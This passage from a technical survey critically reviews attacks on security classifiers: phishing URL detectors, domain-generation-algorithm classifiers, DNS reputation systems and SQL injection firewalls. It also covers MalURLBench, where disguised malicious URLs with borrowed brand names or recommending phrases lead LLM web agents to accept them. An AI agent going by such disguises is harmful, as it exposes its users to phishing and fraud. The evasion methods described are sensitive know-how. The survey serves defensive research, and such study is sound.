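| Sabir and colleagues | Genuine URL of a phishing target | Whoever buys the new name | Syntax under RFC 3986; availability and price |
| Rasheed and colleagues | Malicious URL | The same phisher, if the domain stays | The definition of the attack requires a string that parses as a URL |
| Maneriker and colleagues, look-alikes and hyphens | Benign URL | Unknown | None |
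| Maneriker and colleagues, reordered parameters | Existing URL | The same owner | None |

The missing checks affect what URLTran's labels mean. The hyphen procedure works on any benign domain that splits into English words, and the result counts as phishing even if it belongs to the bank itself or an honest shop. Browsers convert a look-alike host name with Cyrillic letters into an ASCII form that begins with `xn--`. A detector placed after the browser's parser would receive that form, which looks nothing like the bank's name, so its task would differ from that of a detector given the original characters. Maneriker and colleagues also don't say whether any registry would accept a name that mixes Latin and Cyrillic letters.

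The threat model allows the attacker to create any phishing URL, but the test covers only two ways of making one, so the results are little evidence of how the many other allowed URLs would fare.

Maneriker and colleagues are stricter than Sabir and colleagues about false alarms. Only about one URL in 50,000 in their data was phishing, so they compare detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.01 percent. At that rate, on ordinary data, URLTran caught 86.80 percent of phishing URLs and the best earlier detector caught 71.20 percent. Even so, a detector would raise about five false alarms in every 50,000 URLs and catch, on average, less than one phishing URL. At 1 percent, it would raise about 500 false alarms. An unusable detector can therefore look good if an attack test doesn't account for false alarms.

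### What adversarial training gained

In *adversarial training*, the defender adds correctly labeled attack examples to the training data. All three groups tried it and got very different results.

URLTran's detection rate dropped substantially under attack, though Maneriker and colleagues only plot the drop and don't give a figure. After adversarial training, the detector did slightly better on the attacked test set than the original had done on clean data. Rasheed and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced the effect of their attack to less than 7 percent on average. But when Sabir and colleagues retrained 36 of the detectors from the round with 41, these still missed 80 percent of the imitations. Retraining lowered the miss rate for 31 of the 36, with an average improvement of only 5.71 percent, and raised it for the other five.

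The tests differed in how new the attacks were to the detectors. URLTran's training and test sets contained different URLs altered by the same procedures, and its method did not prevent the same brand from appearing in both. Sabir and colleagues retrained detectors on imitations of popular targets and tested them on imitations of less popular ones, such as Alibaba and the retailer Target. The retraining data included every kind of change that URLBUG makes, but mostly applied to names outside the test set.

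The most likely explanation is that the detectors learned particular names and spellings rather than how to recognize imitations in general. Sabir and colleagues reach a similar view because most of the words their detectors used came from phishing URLs aimed at a few popular brands. The comparison can't confirm this, because the studies also used different detectors and data. A cleaner test would be to retrain URLTran on look-alikes of some banks and test it on look-alikes of others.

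Even then, a detector cannot learn from strings alone who registered `bank-of-america.com`. The defender can either retrain it to treat such names as suspicious, which will sometimes flag legitimate ones, or supply other evidence, such as the domain's registration record.

### Language models that decide whether to open a link

A web agent is a language model that browses the web for a user. It has to decide whether to trust a link before opening it. *MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) is a benchmark for this decision. It contains 61,845 disguised URLs, which cover 10 scenarios (such as parcel tracking, job search and weather) and seven kinds of malicious site (such as phishing, fraud and hacked websites).

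Kong and colleagues use a threat model that is nearly the reverse of URLBUG's. They keep the registrable domain of a known malicious site fixed, and the attacker can change only the subdomain, path and parameters. Some disguises put a well-known domain name into one of these parts so that the address resembles a trusted site. Others insert a phrase that recommends the site or describes it as a useful service. The true label stays the same because the domain's owner does not change.

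It is less certain that an attacker could use every such URL, because someone who has hacked a website may not be able to create subdomains. Kong and colleagues checked by hand that the URLs follow the standard. They also had an agent visit three of the disguised sites, and all three opened. This shows that the attack is possible, but three sites are too few to estimate how many of the 61,845 URLs would lead to a page.

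Each scenario had 15 templates, which are disguises that can hold any malicious domain. The experiments combined each template with three sites of each of the seven kinds, giving 315 URLs per scenario and 3,150 in all, far fewer than the full benchmark. Each model judged each URL five times. The agent's instructions included a warning to watch for attacks. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer accepted the link.

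If a model accepted 10 percent or less of the URLs in a scenario, a second language model analysed the failures and rewrote the templates to work better against that model. The table gives the average acceptance rate over the ten scenarios before and after this step, calculated from Kong and colleagues' figures for each scenario.

| Model | Original templates | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 99.9% | not needed |
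| Mistral-Small | 98.2% | not needed |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.9% | not needed |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.5% | not needed |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 84.5% | not needed |
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% | not needed |
| Llama-3-8B | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 38.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 14.1% | 32.9% |

Rewriting the templates is fair, because a real attacker would also adapt to the target. But it makes the right-hand column a poor ranking of the models, since some faced templates tuned against them in several scenarios and others in none. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for the agents of late 2026.

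The table also doesn't show how often each model would accept an ordinary link, which is a more basic problem. Mixtral accepted practically everything, perhaps because the disguises fooled it or perhaps because it accepts any link it receives. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have recognised more of the attacks, or it may refuse more links in general. Some of the scenario texts also describe the link as official or trusted, which encourages a model to accept it whatever the URL looks like.

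Kong and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on four attacks, 20 times each. The model accepted the two that left the URL's structure alone 15 and 20 percent of the time, and the two that manipulated it 60 and 75 percent of the time. Manipulating the structure clearly helped in this test, but the test covered only one model and four examples.

### What made the disguises work

Recommending phrases succeeded 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for borrowed domain names. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the models learned the usual form of famous addresses from their training data and can detect departures from it.

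Acceptance also varied by scenario. Models accepted 82.9 percent of the links about weather and fewer of those about food delivery or parcels, perhaps because these involve money and home addresses. They accepted links with subdomains of up to 20 characters more often than links with longer ones, but the length of the path or the parameters made no difference. An attacker who keeps the same host can therefore add a long, misleading path or parameters without lowering the chance of success.

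The evidence on model size is more limited. Kong and colleagues find that larger models accept fewer malicious links, but they base this on only six models. They also report that mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each word, did worse than others. However, only two of the models were of this type, Mixtral and DeepSeek-Chat, and they differ from the rest in many other ways.

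Links with newer domain endings such as `.link` and `.art` succeeded more often than links with `.com` or `.net`. This contradicts Kong and colleagues' explanation that models find the older endings more normal, and their warning that attackers could use those endings to succeed more often. The pattern may come from a few individual sites, since there were only 21 sites spread over at least eight endings.

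### A filter trained on 280 URLs

As a defence, Kong and colleagues trained a filter called URLGuard, which checks each URL before the agent acts on it. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, one of the most easily fooled models in the test, on 140 malicious and 140 normal URLs. The malicious URLs all came from templates for the online shopping scenario, and the researchers tested the filter on the other nine scenarios.

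URLGuard lowered the average acceptance rate in those nine scenarios from about 98 to about 17 percent. It accepted almost no malicious links in five of them, but still accepted 61 percent in the music scenario and 70 percent in the weather scenario. Kong and colleagues attribute the two high rates to the small training set and say that the filter has not been tested on other kinds of attack. They conclude from the overall improvement that language models lack knowledge of malicious URLs.

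They don't report the false-alarm rate needed to support that conclusion. A filter that rejected every link would have reduced acceptance to zero in all nine scenarios. URLGuard's training included normal URLs, so it probably learned something more useful than that, but the published figures don't show how much. Sabir and colleagues' simplest detectors show the risk, since they caught the most imitations partly because they tended to flag genuine pages too.

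A much simpler defence would also work on this benchmark. Kong and colleagues took all their malicious sites from public blocklists, and their attacker can't change the registrable domain. A program that extracts this domain and looks it up on the same lists would block every URL in the benchmark, whatever the attacker wrote around it. A phisher who buys a new domain for $11.99 would evade this program until somebody reports the domain.

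## Detectors of machine-generated domain names

A phisher who buys a new domain needs a name that people will trust, but malware looks up domain names without anyone seeing them, so its operator can use almost any unregistered name.

A *botnet* is a group of infected machines, called bots, that one operator controls. The bots have to find the operator's control server, and defenders can block a fixed address as soon as they discover it. Many kinds of malware therefore contain a *domain generation algorithm* (DGA), which computes a long list of names from a starting value called the seed. *Command & Control (C2) Traffic Detection Via Algorithm Generated Domain (Dga) Classification* (2025) lists the date, exchange rates and Twitter trends as possible seeds. The operator runs the same algorithm in advance and registers one or a few of the names. Each bot then looks up the names one after another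 in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Most lookups fail because the names don't exist, but eventually the bot reaches a registered name and receives the server's address. A defender who relies on blocking has to block every name on the list, even though the operator has to pay for only one.

Classifiers can detect machine-generated domain names from their spelling. Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers*, trained a neural network on failed domain lookups. A bot usually makes many failed lookups before it reaches its server, so the defender can find the infected machine before it receives commands. The network caught 99.98 percent of generated names and wrongly flagged 0.15 percent of harmless ones.

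Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, showed that such figures depend partly on accidental patterns in the training data. Adding `www.` to the front of a generated name, or changing its ending, could be enough to evade the classifier. They trained another version that reads only the label someone has to register, such as `example` in `login.example.com`. This removed the reliance on those patterns but made detection much worse, so they combined the two classifiers.

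### Any free name will do

Each label in a domain name must follow the letters, digits and hyphen rule and have at most 63 characters, and the whole name can have at most 253. Registrars are also advised to refuse labels with hyphens in both the third and fourth positions, unless the label encodes an international name. An attacker also needs a name that is unregistered. Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, estimate how restrictive this is. If all 160.8 million names under `.com` had six characters, they would take up 6.6 percent of the possible six-character names. With seven characters, the share would be 0.2 percent.

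Let U be the set of valid, unregistered names. The operator can replace any generated name with any member of U, so the admissible set A(x) is U for every x. Typing errors and faulty software also cause lookups of names in U, and a usable classifier must label at least some of these names benign. Every generated name therefore has an admissible replacement that is labeled benign. Robust accuracy on malicious names is then zero for every usable classifier, which makes it useless for comparing detectors.

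*Inline Detection of DGA Domains Using Side Information* (2020) measures a detector's vulnerability by the share of an attacker's names it flags. The attacker also needs many different names, so Drichel and colleagues call an attack name usable only if it fools the classifier and the attack has not produced it before. One of their attacks fooled the classifier with 99.7 percent of its names but produced so many duplicates that only 45 percent were usable.

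This attacker can replace the whole algorithm as easily as a few letters, so a limit on edit distance doesn't describe a real constraint on them. Drichel and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to withstand small changes may fail when the same attack makes larger ones. Small edits are still useful for diagnosis, because a classifier is fragile if changing one character usually reverses its verdict. But passing that test is little evidence that the classifier will catch names from a new algorithm.

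### Problems with earlier tests

Drichel and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier studies of attacks on these classifiers. Only two mentioned a threat model, and only two used real network data. Five studies didn't try to harden the classifier at all. Four trained it on domain names from attacks and tested it only against the same attacks. The other five trained it on one attack and tested it on one or two others.

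The choice of harmless training data had a large effect. In *CharBot*, Peck, Nie and colleagues (2019) presented an algorithm that takes a popular domain name, changes two characters at random and adds a new ending. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, FANCI, a detector with 21 hand-made features, caught 3 percent of CharBot's names when its harmless examples came from a list of popular sites. It caught 98 percent when Drichel, Schüppen and colleagues took the harmless examples from real failed lookups instead. CharBot's names are misspelled popular names, so they resembled the popular sites much more than the failed lookups.

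At the same false-alarm rate, all four detectors in that study caught over 99.9 percent of the names from DeceptionDGA, an algorithm designed to fool FANCI. Drichel and colleagues argue that training on such names provides little evidence about robustness, because the detectors already caught them. They report detection rates above 99 percent for both attacks, but the rates for CharBot were between 98 and 99 percent. At a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, detection fell to 81–94 percent for CharBot and 81–99 percent for DeceptionDGA.

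### Carrying a gradient attack back to a name

Drichel and colleagues assume an attacker who has a complete copy of the classifier. They attack the version that reads only the registered label. Its first layer, the *embedding layer*, uses a table to replace each character with a vector of 128 numbers. An attacker can use a gradient to see how a small change to a number would affect the verdict, but a character can't change by a small amount, such as part of the way from `a` to `b`, so the attacker can't follow the gradient back through the table.

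The attack therefore starts behind the embedding layer. It treats the label as 63 vectors, with a special padding character filling the unused positions, and shifts the numbers until the classifier calls the result harmless. The shifted vectors almost never match real characters exactly. To get a name back, the attack replaces each vector x with the character c whose own vector W_c is nearest to it:

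g(x) = argmin_c D(W_c, x)

D is one of three distance measures. Rounding each vector to the nearest character can put padding in the middle of a label or a hyphen at its end, so the researchers first fix the label's length. They then exclude padding from every position within that length and hyphens from the first and last positions. If the third and fourth characters would both be hyphens, they take the one whose vector is farther from the hyphen's and replace it with the character second-nearest to that vector.

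There are two ways to choose the label's length. *Length cutoff* ends the label where padding first appears, but never before the seventh character. *Length brute force* tries every length from 7 to 63 and keeps the one that fools the classifier most. Pairing each with three distance measures gives six ways of turning vectors into names. Drichel and colleagues combined these with five gradient attacks and added two attacks that change characters directly, for 32 attacks in total.

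This is a rare case in which the inverse feature-mapping problem can be solved with little computation, because each character has its own vector and the rules for a valid label are few enough to enforce during rounding.

The choice of rounding method can still make a vulnerable classifier look robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. With one of the distance measures and rounding with length cutoff, it changed only 0.6 characters per name on average, because most of the shifted vectors rounded back to the original characters. The classifier missed 12 percent of the resulting names. With the same distance measure and rounding by brute force, it missed 99.8 percent.

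HotFlip, one of the two direct attacks, uses gradients to decide which characters to replace. One replacement made the classifier miss 94 percent of names, and two made it miss 99.5 percent. The strongest gradient attacks reached 100 percent but typically changed names beyond recognition, with an average edit distance of 51 in one case. A limit of two edits would have excluded those attacks, though they cost the operator no more than HotFlip does.

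### Training on all attacks but one

Drichel and colleagues hardened the classifier by adversarial training on both the shifted vectors and the finished names. On average, this worked better than training on either alone.

To estimate how a hardened classifier would handle a new attack, they used a *leave-one-group-out* test. They divided the attacks into 13 overlapping groups, one for each of the five gradient attacks, six rounding methods and two direct attacks. For each group, they trained a classifier on everything outside the group and tested it on the group. Comparing the results with those of a classifier trained on every group shows how much the protection depends on having seen the attack before.

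The table gives the share of attack names that the classifier missed. The figures come from the first of five training runs, each on a different split of the data. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeatedly moves the vectors in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. One version limits the total change to the vectors, and the other limits the change to any single number in them. The attacks in the first three rows use length brute force.

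| Attack | Before hardening | Trained on all groups | Trained without this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, total change limited | about 100% | 59% | 77% |
| PGD, each number limited (cosine rounding) | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98% | 25% | 24% |
| HotFlip | over 99% | 96% | 99% |
| MaskDGA, with access to the classifier | 99% | 77% | 92% |

The protection gained by training on the other attacks carried over fully to Carlini–Wagner but mostly did not carry over to MaskDGA. HotFlip succeeded almost every time, whether or not the classifier had trained on it.

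The effect of hardening also varied between training runs. In the first run, the hardened classifier still missed up to 95 percent of names from the two attacks based on AutoAttack, a standard combination of gradient methods. In three of the other runs, it resisted these attacks much better. Drichel and colleagues conclude that a defender should test every hardened classifier again before using it.

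Leaving out one group is a mild test of novelty, because the remaining groups include attacks closely related to the missing one. A harder test uses names from four earlier algorithms that were not used in training. In the first run, hardening reduced the share of missed names from 78 to 48 percent for MaskDGA and from 25 to 18 percent for DeepDGA. It made no real difference for DeceptionDGA, at 74 percent before and after, or for KhaosDGA, at 79 percent before and 80 percent after. Only MaskDGA, which improved the most, was closely related to an attack in the training set.

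The result for DeceptionDGA is surprising because earlier detectors had caught nearly all of its names. Those detectors read the whole domain name, while this one reads only the registered label. The earlier ones most likely relied on the shortcuts that Drichel and Meyer had found, such as the ending or the lack of a subdomain. If so, the 99.9 percent detection rate was not evidence of robustness, because an operator could have removed those clues by adding `www.`.

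Drichel and colleagues call the hardened classifier remarkably robust against most of the attacks they studied, which is too generous because it still misses 96 percent of HotFlip's names. They reply to this kind of objection that an attack without limits will eventually produce names that look just like harmless ones, and that a classifier should pass such names. They are right, but their argument supports the view that a detector can't be secure if it sees only the name. Peck and colleagues had already drawn that conclusion from CharBot. Sidi, Nadler and Shabtai (2019) had also drawn it in *MaskDGA*, and recommended adding other kinds of evidence.

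Their other defence is that a detection system should judge a machine by many lookups. A bot whose names pass 96 percent of the time would still raise about 20 alarms in 500 lookups. That would help against an operator who has to guess which names will pass, but one with a copy of the classifier could test the names first and give the bots only those that pass.

### Hyphens and long names

The attacks also exposed two weaknesses that an operator could exploit without a copy of the classifier. The names that fooled it contained many hyphens, which are rare in the archive of generated names used for training. Many were also longer than 40 characters, while almost no label in the training data was longer than 35.

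Drichel and colleagues wrote two simple algorithms to test these patterns. HyphenDGA replaces about half of a name's characters with hyphens, and LengthDGA adds the letter `i` to the front until the name has 48 characters. The original classifier missed 99.9 percent of the HyphenDGA names and 96.0 percent of the LengthDGA names. After hardening, it missed 40.0 and 2.4 percent, although it had not trained on names from either algorithm.

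This is the best evidence that the hardening was useful. Malware could include either algorithm in a few lines of code, but a gradient attack requires a copy of the classifier and either a large program on every infected machine or a list of names prepared in advance.

### Performance on ordinary traffic

Drichel and colleagues found that hardening improved the classifiers' detection of ordinary DGA names, though it often makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images. They tested the classifiers on 373 million harmless failed lookups from a company network and 1.2 million names from 46 DGAs, recorded or generated about 17 months after the training data. Hardening raised detection from 69.0 to 73.3 percent at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and from 89.5 to 91.5 percent at a rate of 1 percent.

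Even the lower rate would produce about 373,000 false alarms in a month on that network, or roughly 500 an hour. This is another reason to judge a machine by many lookups instead of one.

Average detection of 27 DGAs that were new to the classifiers rose from 75.8 to 80.5 percent. About half of this gain came from one algorithm, Enviserv, for which detection rose from 33 to nearly 100 percent. Both versions caught less than 1 percent of the names from another, Chaes. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for DGA and DNS Exfiltration Detection* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) also reports better detection of unknown DGAs with fine-tuned language models. But recognising unfamiliar malware is easier than recognising names designed to evade detection.

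### Attacking a domain's reputation

A *DNS reputation system* uses the kind of additional evidence that Peck's and Sidi's groups wanted. It scores a domain by its records and history, including the network addresses it has pointed to, the other domains that used those addresses, its popularity and the length of its registration. It can score the few names that the operator registers, but it can't replace a detector that works from failed lookups, because an unregistered name has no records to score.

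In *Practical Attacks Against DNS Reputation Systems*, Galloway, Karakolios and colleagues (2024) built a reference system with 43 features from earlier research. It caught 99.1 percent of malicious domains at a false-alarm rate of 1.3 percent. They found general-purpose attacks on the feature vector impractical because the features are hard to control separately. Pointing a domain to one more address can change the number of addresses, networks and countries associated with it, and the average length of the names that share its addresses. Some of these values also depend on other people's records, so they can change even when the attacker does nothing. This makes the inverse feature-mapping problem, finding an input that produces a chosen feature vector, far harder than it is when the features come only from the spelling of a name.

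Galloway and colleagues instead started from changes that a domain's owner can actually make, and measured their effect on the score. They studied two classes of attack:

- In *mimicry*, the attacker copies some of a reputable domain's DNS records, so that the malicious domain appears to share its infrastructure. The domain must still lead to the attacker's server at least some of the time.
- In *popularity manipulation*, the attacker creates artificial traffic to move the domain up the public rankings that reputation systems consult.

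Of 200 malicious domains that the reference system had caught, 10 percent evaded it with mimicry alone and 2 percent by only ranking among the top million domains. Combining the two allowed 92 percent to evade it. Ranking in the top 500,000 was enough for every domain, even without mimicry.

Galloway and colleagues also tested a commercial system with the vendor's cooperation. The system uses rules written by experts, and copying network addresses didn't work against it. Manipulating popularity worked only in combination with a longer registration. Copying the records that name a domain's DNS servers also worked with a longer registration, which the vendor confirmed was a vulnerability. The researchers estimate that an attacker who has already registered the domain for a year could evade the system for about $10 in two weeks, or for about $15 per domain in a day.

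The paper describes this as a 100 percent success rate, but it reports only eight configurations, some of which failed. The experiment shows that evasion was possible with little effort, but it is too small to show how often evasion would work. Attackers could also bypass the system altogether by having their malware look up domains over an encrypted connection.

Removing the popularity features, which are the easiest to manipulate, made popularity manipulation ineffective against the reference system, and mimicry succeeded for only 2 percent of domains. But detection fell from 99.1 to 94.7 percent, and false alarms rose from 1.3 to 7.0 percent. Removing the features based on the spelling of the name instead made the system easier to fool. A place in the top million then got half of the malicious domains past it, up from 2 percent, probably because the retrained system relied more heavily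 on popularity, which an attacker can buy.

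## SQL injection filters tested with queries that keep their effect

A malware operator can swap one domain name for almost any other, but someone attacking a database has less freedom because a rewritten query still has to steal the data.

Many websites keep their data in a database and request it with commands in SQL. When a user logs in, the site's program may paste the typed name and password into a command that looks for a matching account. In *SQL injection*, an attacker types text that the database treats as part of the command. The text might close the quotation marks early and add a condition that is always true, so that the login succeeds with any password. Developers can prevent this by sending the typed values separately from the command, but that isn't always feasible in a large or mixed system. Many sites therefore also use a *web application firewall*, which blocks incoming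 requests that look like attacks. Some use hand-written rules, and others use trained classifiers.

Researchers who test these firewalls build the admissible set by starting with an attack that works and applying only changes that should preserve its meaning. If they do preserve it, every result parses and still serves the attacker's purpose.

### Seven operators and a guided search

Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues (2020), in *WAF-A-MoLE*, present a tool with seven operators:

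| Operator | Example of the change |
|---|---|
| Case swapping | `SELECT` becomes `sElecT` |
| White space substitution | A space becomes a tab or a line break |
| Comment injection | An empty comment appears between two words |
| Comment rewriting | The text inside a comment changes |
| Integer encoding | `42` becomes `0x2A` or `(SELECT 42)` |
| Operator swapping | `=` becomes `LIKE` |
| Logical invariant | A condition gains "and" followed by something that is always true |

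The attacker needs to see the classifier's score for each query, from 0 for harmless to 1 for malicious. WAF-A-MoLE keeps a queue of query variants with the lowest score first. It takes the first variant, changes it at random in several ways, scores the results and adds only those that score lower than their parent. Older variants stay in the queue, so the search can return to them if a line of changes stops lowering the score. The search ends when a variant scores low enough for the firewall to let it through.

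The targets were nine classifiers of three kinds. WAF-Brain is a neural network that reads a query in blocks of five characters and tries to predict the character after each block. Four classifiers count tokens, such as keywords and comparison operators. The other four are versions of SQLiGoT, which represents a query as a graph that links nearby tokens.

Some of the classifiers flagged too many harmless queries to be usable as firewalls to begin with. The share of harmless queries flagged, calculated from precision and recall on 8,000 harmless and 8,000 malicious queries, was about 98 percent for one token-based classifier and about 16 percent for two versions of SQLiGoT.

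Demetrio and colleagues started from a single malicious query that all nine classifiers flagged with full confidence. They compared one guided run with the best of 100 runs that applied the operators at random. WAF-Brain's score fell quickly, and the token-based classifiers also did badly. All four versions of SQLiGoT resisted the random changes, but the guided search eventually evaded all four.

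Demetrio and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. Token counts discard so much information that 40,000 training queries shrank to 8,731 samples, only 768 of them harmless, and the two classes overlapped. SQLiGoT's graphs keep more of the query's structure. The experiment found a weakness in each classifier, but it started from a single query, so it doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

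### Whether the rewritten queries still work

WAF-A-MoLE edits queries by matching patterns in the text and doesn't run the results. In *AdvSQLi*, Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024) used it to rewrite 100 attacks into about 10,000 variants, ran them on six vulnerable web services, and compared the output with that of the originals. They built the services from two versions of MySQL and three versions of programming languages. After four steps, half of the variants no longer worked. If every step was equally likely to break a query, each one would have broken about 16 percent of the queries that still worked.

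Some of the damage came from replacing text inside longer words. The tool changed the MySQL operator `rlike` to `r=` by replacing the `like` inside it, and changed `order` to `||der` by replacing the `or`. Demetrio and colleagues' starting query contained neither `rlike` nor `order`, so these faults may not have affected their experiment, but they matter when someone applies the tool to thousands of varied attacks.

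Even a correctly applied operator may preserve a query's meaning in one database but not in another. MySQL normally treats `||` as "or", while PostgreSQL uses it to join two strings. Demetrio and colleagues' example of case swapping also changes the capitals in a quoted user name. MySQL ignores case by default when it compares text, but PostgreSQL doesn't, so an attack that depends on a particular account could fail there. Replacing `=` with `LIKE` preserves meaning between two plain numbers but not between arbitrary strings, because `LIKE` treats `%` and `_` as wildcards.

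Whether a changed query keeps its effect also depends on where the text is inserted. Inside quotation marks, `42` and `0x2A` are different strings. In a URL, the `#` in an SQL comment starts the URL's fragment, so the rest of the attack never reaches the server. Qu and colleagues had to adjust their operators for each way of sending a request.

Qu and colleagues' own tool parses the malicious part of the query into a tree. It keeps table names and the text that joins the attack to the surrounding command, and replaces other parts with equivalents from a hand-written grammar. All of its variants worked in the six services, but they don't claim strict equivalence in every case because the only practical check they know of is comparing results.

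Comparing results covers only the databases the researchers built, and two queries that agree on one database may disagree on another. *SeQLean* (2026) describes a checker, built on the proof assistant Lean, that either shows that two queries return the same table on every possible database or finds a database on which they differ. *SeQLean* uses the checker to detect attacks by comparing the query the developer intended with the one the server ran. The same kind of check could test whether a rewritten attack is equivalent to the original.

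However, an attacker's query does not have to be fully equivalent to the original. An attacker who wants a list of passwords can use any query that returns it, even if that query also returns other columns.

### What the operators can't reach

Let O(x) be the set of queries that the operators can produce from an attack x. Even if every operator preserves the attack's effect, O(x) is only part of the admissible set A(x), and the search tries only some of the queries in O(x). A classifier that detects every query the search tries may still miss others in O(x), or queries in A(x) that the operators can't produce.

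AdvSQLi adds operators, such as one that replaces an always-true comparison with a quite different one, and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of changes and spends more effort on the promising ones. WAF-A-MoLE got 43 percent of attacks past one neural network set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and AdvSQLi got 91 percent past it. A tester using only WAF-A-MoLE would have concluded that up to 57 percent of the attacks could not evade the network, but at most 9 percent of them could not.

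AdvSQLi's larger set of operators doesn't explain this by itself, because a random search with the same operators succeeded only 28 percent of the time. Qu and colleagues also had no databases to run the queries on in this test, so WAF-A-MoLE's 43 percent may include broken queries.

AdvSQLi also got attacks past all seven firewall products it was tested on, which reveal only whether they block a request. The success rates depended heavily on how the request carried the query. Amazon's firewall missed 8 percent of unaltered attacks sent as ordinary URL parameters, and AdvSQLi got 14 percent of the rest through. When the same parameters were sent as JSON, the firewall missed 63 percent of unaltered attacks, and AdvSQLi got nearly all the rest through. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, had a similar weakness because by design it doesn't parse JSON in URL parameters. As with URLs,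 the defence and the application parsed the same input differently. Three of the vendors had fixed the flaws by publication.

On another neural network, normalising queries by removing comments and control characters and making letter case uniform lowered AdvSQLi's success rate only from 26 to 25 percent. Adversarial training lowered it to 18 percent, but accuracy on ordinary data fell from 99.9 to 96.1 percent.

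### Learning how much each firewall rule should count

In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2025) found adversarial training much more effective. They used the ModSecurity firewall with the Core Rule Set, a public collection of patterns that includes 62 rules for SQL injection. Experts have given each rule a weight from 2 to 5. The firewall adds up the weights of the rules that a request triggers and blocks the request if the total exceeds a threshold. An administrator can choose one of four levels, each adding rules to the one below.

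Floris and colleagues let a classifier learn the weights. The feature mapping φ turns a query z into 62 zeros and ones, one for each rule, and a linear classifier computes

f(z) = w · φ(z) + b

where w contains the learned weights and b is a constant. They also trained random forests, which combine many decision trees and can take account of how rules occur together.

Floris and colleagues hardened the classifiers in two ways. One defends against an attacker who can switch up to λ rules on or off. Such an attacker can change a linear classifier's score by at most λ times the largest absolute weight, so training can limit the damage by keeping every weight small. They call the resulting classifier SecSVM. It needs no example attacks, but it assumes that the attacker can switch rules independently, which real changes to a query seldom allow.

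The other way uses real strings. The researchers rewrote a quarter or half of the malicious training queries with WAF-A-MoLE and retrained the classifiers on them. To test the retrained classifiers, they ran WAF-A-MoLE again on every malicious test query, separately against each classifier, with up to 2,000 tries. This is fairer than reusing old attack queries, which a retrained classifier might recognise.

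The table gives the percentage of attacks detected at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The harmless half of the first dataset is made up of queries generated from a small grammar, and the harmless half of the second is made up of real web requests. The learned classifiers use all four levels of rules.

| Classifier | Generated data, no attack | Generated data, attacked | Real requests, no attack | Real requests, attacked |
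|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity at its best level | 66.8 | 45.9 | 92.8 | 59.5 |
| Linear, learned weights | 86.8 | 64.0 | 99.4 | 69.9 |
| Linear, retrained on rewritten queries | 85.3 | 82.6 | 99.3 | 93.5 |
| Random forest | 87.0 | 64.3 | 99.6 | 87.5 |
| Random forest, retrained | 87.2 | 84.9 | 99.7 | 95.1 |
| SecSVM | 82.6 | 58.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| SecSVM, retrained | 84.2 | 81.8 | 99.7 | 98.4 |

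Retraining barely reduced performance on ordinary queries and undid most of the attack's gains. The paper's headline claim of 85 percent more robustness is a relative increase, from ModSecurity's 45.9 percent to the retrained random forest's 84.9 percent.

These detection rates hold only for WAF-A-MoLE's seven operators, which the researchers used in both training and testing. Floris and colleagues found that the attack avoided triggering more than a third of the rules, had no effect on some, and accidentally triggered others through traces that the operators leave behind. Retraining moved weight from the rules the attack avoided to the other two groups. These traces are what Pierazzi and colleagues call side effects, and here they helped the defender. An attacker with different operators might not leave them, and the paper doesn't test one. The researchers also never ran the rewritten queries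 on a database, so some of the "attacks" would have been harmless if the tool still had the faults that Qu and colleagues found.

### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors often start from a language model. In *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection*, Musoke, Badii and Ashlam (2026) use a small language model to turn each query into numbers. Three classifiers take these numbers as input, and a final network combines their outputs. The detector's accuracy falls from 99.81 percent to 99.77 percent under attack.

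The attack behind the second figure changes the classifiers' outputs rather than the queries. Each of the three classifiers outputs two probabilities, and the attack shifts these six numbers by up to 0.10 before they reach the final network. A rewritten query that fooled all three classifiers could shift them far more, so the figure is little evidence of robustness to SQL injection. Musoke and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure evasion with real queries. In a separate test, they disguised the malicious queries in common ways and found that changing case and white space made no difference because the language model ignores both. This makes two of WAF-A-MoLE's seven operators ineffective on every query, without adversarial training.

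*Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with BERT-GNN for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) also uses a sensitivity analysis on perturbed inputs to measure robustness. Such an analysis is a weak substitute for an attack if it reports average changes, because an attacker needs only one variant that works.

### The same search for other kinds of input

*URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this kind of attack into a toolkit. It treats every possible input as a point in a graph and every allowed change as a link between two points. The user specifies the allowed changes and any constraints on the result, such as a maximum number of edits or a field that must equal the sum of two others. The toolkit searches for a path from the original input to one the classifier gets wrong.

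The user also chooses how to search. The most thorough option tries every available change and keeps the best few results at each step. Faster options use a table of past effects or a trained model to estimate which changes will help. The toolkit can rank results by the classifier's error or by their distance to a feature vector that an ordinary gradient attack has already found.

Eykholt and colleagues didn't test it on SQL. They tried three other kinds of input:

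| Input | Declared changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applications, five classifiers | Up to two changes among seven fields | 58–100% with the thorough search |
| Domain names, half of them machine-generated | Up to three character edits, with the ending fixed | 85% with the thorough search, 23% at random |
| Windows malware | Up to three changes, such as packing the file or adding sections | 38 of 93 files, with a trained model guiding the search |

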